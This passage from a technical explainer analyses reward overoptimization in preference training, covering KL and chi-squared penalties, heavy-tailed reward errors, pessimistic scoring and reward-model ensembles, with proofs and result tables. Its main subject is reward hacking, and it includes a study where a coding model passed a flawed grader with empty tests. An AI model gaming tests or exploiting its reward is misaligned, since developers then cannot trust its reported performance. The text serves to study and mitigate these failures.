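The remedies are harder to transfer to preference training. A control loop measures its output continuously, so the designer can see when the plant starts to deviate from the model. In preference training, the corresponding error is the gap between proxy and true reward on the actor's current responses, and measuring it takes new judgments. Without them, a developer has no equivalent of the small rise in mismatch that prompted Dehghani and colleagues to fit a new model.

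Most of these methods also assume that the plant is linear, meaning its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input alone. Engineers can therefore test a plant at a limited number of frequencies and predict its response to any mixture of them. Text has no comparable rule, so knowing how people judge two responses doesn't determine how they would judge a third that combines them.

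Finally, control engineers can measure the distance between two controllers and compare it directly with a stability margin. In preference training, developers can measure how far the next policy has moved in KL divergence, but they have no accepted equivalent of the margin, which would be a measurement of the current policy that shows how far the next one can safely move.

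## Guarantees for a policy that stays close to the critic's data

Preference training has no stability margin of the kind control engineers use, but a few theorems serve a similar purpose. They show that training on a frozen critic can't do harm if the critic is accurate enough on the base policy's responses and the new policy stays close enough to the base policy. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how we measure closeness, and the usual measure, KL divergence, is a weak one.

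### What the KL penalty does to each response

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the proxy reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

This follows from substituting $\pi_\beta$ into the objective, which gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

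The penalty allows every response that the base policy can give. If one response leads another by $\beta$ points in proxy reward, its odds against the other grow about 2.7-fold. In the three-response example, "odd" leads "plain" by 4 points, so its odds against "plain" grow about 4-fold at $\beta=3$, 55-fold at $\beta=1$ and nearly 3,000-fold at $\beta=0.5$.

| $\beta$ | plain | good | odd | Proxy reward | True reward |
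|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.376 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.47 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 3.67 | −1.704 |

This is the overoptimization curve that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, here worked out from the formula alone. The turning point has a simple meaning. As the penalty weakens, the true reward changes at the rate

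$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r,\hat r),$$

so it rises as long as the two rewards correlate positively on the current policy's responses. The covariance is 0.15 under the base policy and reaches zero at a $\beta$ of about 3.35, where the true reward peaks at 0.397.

The peak is only 0.027 above the untrained policy, although always answering "good" would earn 1. The critic isn't the only cause of this shortfall, because best-of-6 sampling with the same critic earns 0.78. The KL solution earns the most proxy reward possible for its KL divergence, and in this example shifting probability to "odd" raises proxy reward with the least divergence. Best-of-$n$ earns less proxy reward for the same KL divergence, but it can never make a response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the untrained policy.

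### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Write $\rho$ for that correlation, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. For any policy that never does anything the base policy never does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_0,r)}{\sigma_r}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat r)-J(\pi_0,\hat r)}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

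The left side is the true improvement. The right side contains the proxy improvement, which a developer can measure, minus a penalty for how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved. The proof is short:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call the results $z$ for the true reward and $\hat z$ for the proxy.
2. Let $w=\hat z-\rho z$ be the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, $w$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$.
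3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of $w$ to at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$.
4. Any proxy improvement beyond that amount must come from $\rho z$, so the true reward has improved too.

In the three-response example, $\rho$ is about 0.46. At $\beta=3$ the proxy reward has risen by 0.26 standard deviations and the penalty term is 0.24. The small remainder guarantees a true gain of about 0.022, and the actual gain is 0.026. At $\beta=2$ the guarantee is 0.0059 against an actual gain of 0.0061. At $\beta=1$ the chi-squared divergence has reached 5.8, and the theorem guarantees no gain at all: it allows a loss of up to 0.50, and the actual loss is 0.38. (A tighter bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which considers the worst reward function with the same correlation, matches the actual change exactly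 in this example.)

The theorem also suggests a different training objective. Instead of subtracting a KL penalty, a developer can maximize the lower bound itself, which amounts to maximizing

$$J(\pi,\hat r)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the example, the best policy under this objective answers "good" about 89% of the time, "odd" about 11% of the time, and never "plain". Its guaranteed gain is 0.19. Its true reward is 0.68, compared with 0.397 for the best KL-penalized policy with the same critic.

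The guarantee is still conservative. The policy that always answers "good" has a real gain of 0.63, but the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of 0.20.

### What a developer would have to know

The theorem takes $\rho$ as given, so a wrong value can lead to a false guarantee for a bad policy. A developer who believed $\rho$ was 0.8 in the example would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.18 at $\beta=1$, where the policy has actually lost 0.38.

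Estimating $\rho$ from a sample is hard because the sample can miss rare responses. "Odd" makes up 1% of the base policy's responses, so 100 random responses include no example of it 37% of the time. The proxy is exactly right about the other two responses, so such a sample gives an estimate of $\rho=1$, which removes the penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the critic's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then the correlation $\rho$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. Ordinary prediction accuracy can therefore establish the guarantee, but only if the critic is fairly accurate. In the example, the squared error (0.36) exceeds the variance (0.29), so the condition gives no useful bound on $\rho$.

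Knowing the correlation may not help either. For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the same paper constructs a problem in which some policy would improve both rewards, yet no policy raises the lower bound above zero. In these problems, the policy has a real choice in only one state. At least half of the variation in proxy scores comes from the other states, and this variation increases $\sigma_{\hat r}$ and therefore the penalty.

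When a whole response counts as one action, there is a way around this obstacle. Every policy faces the same prompts, so we can subtract each prompt's average score under the base policy from both rewards without affecting any comparison between policies. If the correlation that remains is positive, a small shift toward higher-scoring responses, $\pi=\pi_0(1+t\hat z)$, always has a positive guarantee of

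$$t\,\sigma_r\,\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}.$$

Here $t$ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and it can grow until the lowest-scoring response reaches probability zero. Each unit of $t$ guarantees a gain of 0.63 standard deviations in true reward when $\rho=0.9$, but only 0.05 when $\rho=0.1$. Some progress can therefore always be guaranteed, but very little when the critic is weak.

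### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments where training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. Besides the traffic simulator, they used:

- a pandemic simulator, in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out political costs;
- a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy gives insulin and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's price;
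- RLHF on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward;
- a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

Outside RLHF, the occupancy divergence can't be calculated directly, so a second network was trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output was used to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each pair. Training alternated between this network and the policy.

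The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
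| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Some penalty is clearly better than none. The occupancy penalty's biggest advantage over the action penalty is in glucose control, where it recovers most of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while the action penalty recovers none. The choice between KL and chi-squared matters less. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the states visited. In RLHF, KL and chi-squared had similar medians, but one of the five KL runs produced a policy that beat the starting model only 12% of the time, according to a GPT-4o mini judge, compared with 52% for the worst chi-squared run.

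These results support the type of penalty more than the exact guarantee. The team chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. Outside RLHF, the best chi-squared penalties on states and actions had a $\lambda$ of at most a fifth of $\sigma_{\hat r}$, but the theorem gives a value that low only when the correlation is about 0.98 or more. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\sigma_{\hat r}$ should be safe for any positive correlation, yet in glucose control it produced −113.3, well below the base policy. An exact solution of the objective couldn't have done worse than the base policy, which suggests that errors in estimating the divergence or in optimizing the policy can outweigh the theorem's protection.

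### Why penalizing actions fails over long tasks

An action penalty can miss small differences that add up over many steps. The glucose policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so the penalty stays small. But the effects accumulate, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Suppose a machine starts in a safe state, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a damaged state. A new policy has a 2% chance. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted share of time in the damaged state rises from 50% to 66%. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over time, is 0.0013, while the KL divergence between the states they visit is 0.057, about 43 times as large.

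The gap widens as tasks get longer. If we reduce the two probabilities and lengthen the horizon in proportion, the average action divergence goes to zero, but the share of time in the damaged state hardly changes. If a proxy overrates the damaged state, the new policy would then score well on it with almost no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on average action divergence can guarantee safety. For any correlation and any divergence in a broad family, there is a problem in which a policy improves the penalized objective but does worse than the base policy.

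Standard RLHF largely avoids this failure. When the whole response is one action, action and occupancy divergence are the same. They are also the same when each token is an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so the KL terms summed over the tokens equal the occupancy KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ when developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. For example, an agent that makes a small change to a file early on may spend the rest of the task dealing with its effects.

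### When a tiny KL divergence buys a huge score

The KL penalty also has a weakness that does not depend on task length. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true reward plus error and examines how often the base policy produces very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential in $t$, for example as the power law $1/t^3$. A normally distributed error is light-tailed.

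With heavy-tailed error, a policy can gain as much proxy reward as it likes at almost no KL cost. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a very high threshold $t$, and raise the probability of responses whose error exceeds $t$ to $c/t$. Leave the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.
2. These responses now add at least about $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average proxy reward.
3. The KL cost is at most about
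$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{error}>t)}.$$
For a heavy-tailed error the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ rises.

If $c=10$ and the tail follows a power law of $1/t^3$, a threshold of 1,000 lets the policy gain at least 10 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003, and 99.999% of the policy's responses are ordinary. Its true reward therefore stays about the same, provided that true quality isn't heavy-tailed as well. With an exponential tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

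The same problem appears in the reweighting formula. For a heavy-tailed proxy, the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the base policy is infinite for every positive $\beta$. The formula then has no finite $Z$ to divide by, and the penalized objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty is.

Real systems can't fail in exactly this way. A language model with a length limit, for example, has finitely many possible responses, so its scores have a maximum. The result still matters if scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. Capping the scores also prevents this failure, but a cap can introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped. They also note that training may not find these low-KL policies, even where they exist.

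They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of responses would create a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and two reward models are a small sample.

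### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that true quality has no upper limit. This fits the earlier example with normally distributed noise.

Open reward models seem to have light tails, yet policies still overoptimize them. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the independence assumption fails. It fails in the three-response example, where the only error is at most 6 points but falls on the worst response.

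Weaker assumptions don't rescue the result. Suppose that true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the critic is exact for very good and very bad responses. For responses within one standard deviation of average, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error then averages zero at every level of quality, and it is light-tailed. But almost all of the very highest scores now go to middling responses with lucky noise, so choosing responses with ever higher scores can't raise average quality much above one standard deviation. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as zero. It is in fact one, because the best of the middling responses need the least luck.)

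### Replacing KL with chi-squared

The critic's average error on a new policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$, where $\varepsilon$ is its root-mean-square error under the base policy and $C_\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. A penalty that grows faster than this bound can cancel the error however far the policy moves. A KL penalty doesn't grow fast enough. If a policy always gives one response with base probability $p$, its KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$, while the error can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$. With $p=10^{-12}$, the KL divergence is about 28 and the error can reach a million times $\varepsilon$.

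Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this observation. Their central argument is easiest to follow with an explicit reward model. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize $J(\pi,\hat r)-\beta C_\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy we would like to match. Combining the error bound for both policies with the fact that $\hat\pi$ has the higher penalized score gives

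$$J(\pi^*,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\beta C_{\pi^*}+\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}-\beta C_{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$ for any $\hat\pi$. A large $\beta$ holds back even good policies, which increases the middle term, while a small $\beta$ allows more overoptimization. The two effects balance at $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}})$, where the total shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$. This is eight times the lower bound from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, so no method can do much better in general.

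In the three-response example, with "always good" as the policy to match, the bound is a weak 1.9. The actual shortfall is 0.31.

The bound depends on the coverage of the policy we want to match, not of every policy the actor might reach. It is still too loose to help when that policy always gives one particular long answer, because $C_\pi$ is then extremely large. A policy that samples from the best tenth of the base policy's responses has a $C_\pi$ of only 10. The guarantee is therefore useful for choosing better among the kinds of response the base policy already gives, but offers little for new kinds.

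### Testing chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the KL solution so that each policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt, and then adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict the labelers' choices. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z=\pi/\pi_0$ with $z+\log z$.

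With rewards between 0 and $R$, the KL solution can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. The new method limits this factor to roughly $1+R/\beta$. For $R=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the limits are about 3,000 and 9.

The formal guarantee has the same form as the simplified one, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons. It assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal policy, and that the implied rewards stay within limits. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is again about 3,000 for $R=4$, so it is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that are unknown in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences are too inconsistent for any single score to describe, coverage of one good policy is no longer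 enough for any method.

They compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
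| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The new method does better when the settings are bad. With a weak penalty and four passes, DPO's summaries almost never won, while the chi-squared policy's still won about half the time. The new method can still overoptimize, and its win rate also fell after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. Part of the gap between the methods arises because the same $\beta$ restrains the policy more under the new method than under DPO.

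### Safety by not learning

Any penalty prevents reward hacking if it is strong enough, because in the limit it keeps the policy from changing at all. A penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how much legitimate improvement it still allows.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with a discouraging result for KL in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed automatic grader, which accepted any solution that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. An empty test therefore earned full marks. This fixed critic was a program, not a learned model, but the policy could exploit it in the same way.

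They measured true accuracy with proper tests under four system prompts (the instructions that precede a user's request). The figures below are averages over the four prompts, except for the range of cheating rates.

| Training | Accuracy | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL penalty under a different prompt | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

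The ordinary KL penalty eliminated cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt. On average, training with the penalty achieved less than a fifth of the improvement that unpenalized training did. That improvement was small and varied considerably between runs, so the fraction is rough.

The last row shows the method Zhao and colleagues propose. They trained the model under one system prompt but applied the KL penalty to its behavior under the default prompt, which has no system message. This suppressed cheating even under the training prompt and kept the gains in accuracy. None of the theorems here explains why, because the penalty puts no direct limit on how far the policy moves under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to discover the exploit, which would leave training with nothing to reinforce.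 That might not work for an exploit the base policy already uses occasionally, like "odd" in the three-response example.

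## Scoring cautiously where the critic's data are thin

A penalty on divergence discourages every response that the base policy rarely gives. But some rare responses closely resemble ones that people have compared many times, so the critic may score them accurately. Pessimism is more selective. It keeps the critic frozen but trains the actor on a low estimate of each reward, which is close to the critic's score where there are many relevant comparisons and far below it where there are few.

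### A confidence set around the reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for rewards that are linear in known features. Each response has a list of $d$ features $\phi$, which might come from the last hidden layer of a language model. Its true reward is the weighted sum $\theta^*\cdot\phi$, and only the weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. The method has four steps:

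1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ to the comparisons in the usual way for a reward model, which statisticians call maximum-likelihood estimation.
2. For each of the $n$ comparisons, let $u_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and compute $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$. This matrix is large in the directions where the compared responses often differed.
3. Keep all the weights that the data don't rule out, meaning every $\theta$ with
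$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)}\;\le\; f,\qquad f=\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$
With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true weights. $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ here depends on how far apart two rewards can be. (If they can differ by 4 points, $1/\gamma$ is about 57.)
4. Score each policy by the worst weights in the set, and choose the policy with the highest score. If $\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features of the policy's responses, measured from a fixed reference point, the score is at least
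$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot\phi_\pi-f\sqrt{\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_\pi}.$$

The guarantee follows quickly. If the set contains the true weights, $\hat J$ never overstates any policy's true reward. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ therefore earns at least $\hat J(\hat\pi)$, which is at least $\hat J(\pi^*)$ for the best policy $\pi^*$. So the loss is at most the amount by which the method underrates $\pi^*$:

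$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2f\sqrt{\phi_{\pi^*}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_{\pi^*}}.$$

The square root measures coverage. As long as it stays bounded, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The data have to cover the best policy, or whichever policy the developer wants to match, but they needn't cover the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

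### One unlucky comparison

Their counterexample shows what can happen without the penalty. It has four responses and two features that matter, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. Labelers compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C only once.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate if B beats C | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | about $c$ |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | $c$ |
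| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | about $c/\sqrt n$ |

C is 1 point better than B, but under the Bradley-Terry model a labeler still prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit sets the weight on feature 1 to the largest allowed value, about 1.36, because this one result is the only evidence about that weight. An actor that trusts the estimate picks A and loses 1 point compared with D. Further comparisons of A and B don't help, because both have feature 1. The proof shows that the average loss is above 0.1 for $n$ above 500, and for very large $n$ the loss is about 0.27.

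The penalty for A and B doesn't shrink as $n$ grows either, because $c=f\sqrt n$ in the table doesn't depend on $n$. If the confidence set contains the true weight of −1 as well as the estimate of 1.36, $c$ must be at least 2.36, which lowers A's score to its true reward of −0.9 or below. D's penalty does vanish, so with enough comparisons the pessimistic policy switches from C, which loses 0.1, to D, which loses nothing.

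The data cover D even though nobody compared it with anything, because D differs from C in exactly the way that A differs from B. Pessimistic scoring can therefore favor a new response, but only if the features are right and their effects on the reward are additive. A divergence penalty would rule D out if the base policy never gave it, because the chi-squared divergence would be infinite.

Cautious scoring can't help when the best response depends on a feature that the comparisons never varied. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one response is worth 1 point and the others are worth at most 0. Only the best response has a certain feature, and it appears in no comparison. The data therefore contain no information about that feature's weight, so the pessimistic policy assumes the worst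 and never gives the response, however many comparisons there are. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its coverage term is infinite here.

Neural networks are harder to handle, and Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable with them. Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier paper's error bound for nonlinear rewards stays above zero even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues' bound shrinks to zero with more data if the comparisons vary enough. Both analyses assume that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true reward exactly.

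### Using disagreement as the measure of uncertainty

A confidence set for a large reward model is hard to compute, so developers use substitutes such as an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. Suppose five models give "odd" scores of 4, 4, 1, −1 and −2, and all give "good" a score of 1. The average for "odd" is 1.2, so an actor trained on the average still prefers "odd". Taking the minimum instead gives "odd" −2, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives it −1.9. "Good" still scores 1 under both rules, so an actor trained on either would prefer it.

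Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models per ensemble. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in random seed, which set the output layer's starting values and the order of the examples. With best-of-$n$ sampling and $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the team flipped a quarter of the labels. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

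The two cautious rules were less effective with PPO, where they reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large to do the same. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so their benefit wasn't limited to small critics.

Later tests of ensembles have been less favorable. In the RLHF environment of Laidlaw and colleagues, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that an ensemble raised the true reward from 15.97 to only 16.12, compared with 16.51 for the chi-squared penalty on occupancy. The ensemble's policy had a higher proxy reward than the policy trained with the penalty. The ensemble method came from a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, subtitled *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate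 but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

### Distance in the reward model's own features

A single reward model can also supply a measure of unfamiliarity. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from October 2025, describes a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, $h(y)$, before scoring it. An extra term in training, called an information bottleneck, discourages $h$ from keeping details that don't help to predict preferences. The researchers then compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ of $h$ over the starting policy's responses, and train the actor on

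$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\sqrt{(h(y)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(h(y)-\mu)}.$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to changes in directions where ordinary responses vary little. A change of 1 unit counts as 1 in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, and as 10 where it is 0.1.

The new penalty has nearly the same form as that of Zhu and colleagues. If each comparison pairs two independent responses from the starting policy, the covariance of their feature differences is twice the covariance of the features themselves. But the new penalty applies to each response separately, so unusual responses can't cancel out in the policy's average. Developers also have to tune $\lambda$, whereas the theorem gives a formula for $f$ based on the amount of data.

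Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were much further from the mean than normal responses. Standard reward models, trained without the bottleneck, didn't show this pattern. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses, as judged by GPT-4 on helpfulness prompts, for policies trained with the new reward model and the distance penalty.

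| Opponent | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66 / 24 / 10 | 76 / 15 / 9 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 46 / 38 / 17 | 62 / 24 / 14 |
| Ensemble, variance subtracted | 50 / 34 / 16 | 56 / 28 / 16 |
| New reward model, no distance penalty | 28 / 48 / 24 | 32 / 49 / 19 |

The last row shows the effect of the penalty alone, which is small here, so most of the advantage over ensembles seems to come from the better reward model. The penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where the penalized Llama policy beat the unpenalized one 39% to 16%.

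### The worst reward with a given correlation

The correlated-proxy theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues bounds the harm one proxy can cause. *Robust Optimization* (2026) turns a tighter version of that bound into a max-min method, in which the actor maximizes its reward under the worst reward function that has a chosen correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the base policy's behavior.

There is no need to search through these functions, because the worst case has a formula. Let $\hat G$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

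$$\rho\,\hat G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})-\hat G^2}.$$

Part of any change in behavior favors actions with higher proxy scores. That part contributes $\hat G^2$ to the chi-squared divergence, and its effect on the true reward is known from $\rho$. Subtracting $\hat G^2$ from the divergence leaves only the contribution from the rest of the change, whose effect is unknown.

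In the three-response example, only two reward functions have the right mean, standard deviation and correlation. One is the true reward, and the other gives "plain" about 0.4, "good" 0.2 and "odd" 5.7. The correlation alone doesn't show whether "odd" is terrible or excellent. The max-min policy hedges by answering "good" 91% of the time and "odd" 9%. This guarantees a gain of 0.35, which is also the actual gain, and brings the true reward to 0.72. The best policy under the looser bound reached a true reward of 0.68, with a guaranteed gain of 0.19.

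The real tests used the five environments from Laidlaw and colleagues. The results below come from new runs, so they don't match the earlier table. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the base policy at 0, and leave out behavior that the base policy never showed.

| Environment | Base policy, true reward | Chi-squared penalty, true reward | Max-min, true reward | Chi-squared penalty, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
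|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min training greatly improves the worst case in four of the five environments, and its policies beat the base policy on the true reward in all five. But every worst-case figure is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement for any of these policies. Copying the base policy would score 0, so the negative figures must come from errors in estimation or optimization, as with the chi-squared penalty in glucose control.

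The choice of $\rho$ matters. In the tomato grid, training with $\rho=0.4$ gave a true reward of 8.24, but $\rho=0.1$ gave only 0.13 and $\rho=0.7$ only 0.16, both far below the base policy. In theory, assuming too low a correlation should be safe, because it only lowers the guaranteed gain of a policy that raises the proxy reward. The collapse at $\rho=0.1$ is another sign that the training doesn't solve the stated problem accurately.

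### When the whole ensemble is wrong together

Taking the lowest score protects the actor only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. If each of five models had an independent 10% chance of overrating it, all five would do so one time in 100,000. This would rise to one time in ten if they always made the same mistakes. If the models share an upward bias of 2 points and also have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the five scores is on average about 1.16 below their mean, so it is still about 0.84 too high.

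Models trained on the same data are likely to share many mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, an ensemble with different seeds wouldn't help, because the fit has only one solution. All five models would reach it, agree perfectly and choose A.

Ensemble members could instead learn from different comparisons, but each would then have less data. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset because smaller datasets led to higher validation loss and worse performance. Using different random seeds can be enough when the data don't determine the scores, as in the small gridworld where averaging five networks prevented the failures.

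The theorem's assumptions exclude this problem. The confidence set contains all the weights that the data don't rule out, including ones that no training run would produce, so it doesn't depend on five models happening to disagree.

### When the actor exploits the penalty

Subtracting a fixed penalty function from a frozen critic's score produces another frozen critic. The actor can then learn to produce responses that score highly and also appear similar to the critic's training data. For example, the Mahalanobis penalty can't distinguish a harmful response from an ordinary one if both have the same compressed representation, and the information bottleneck is designed to discard detail.

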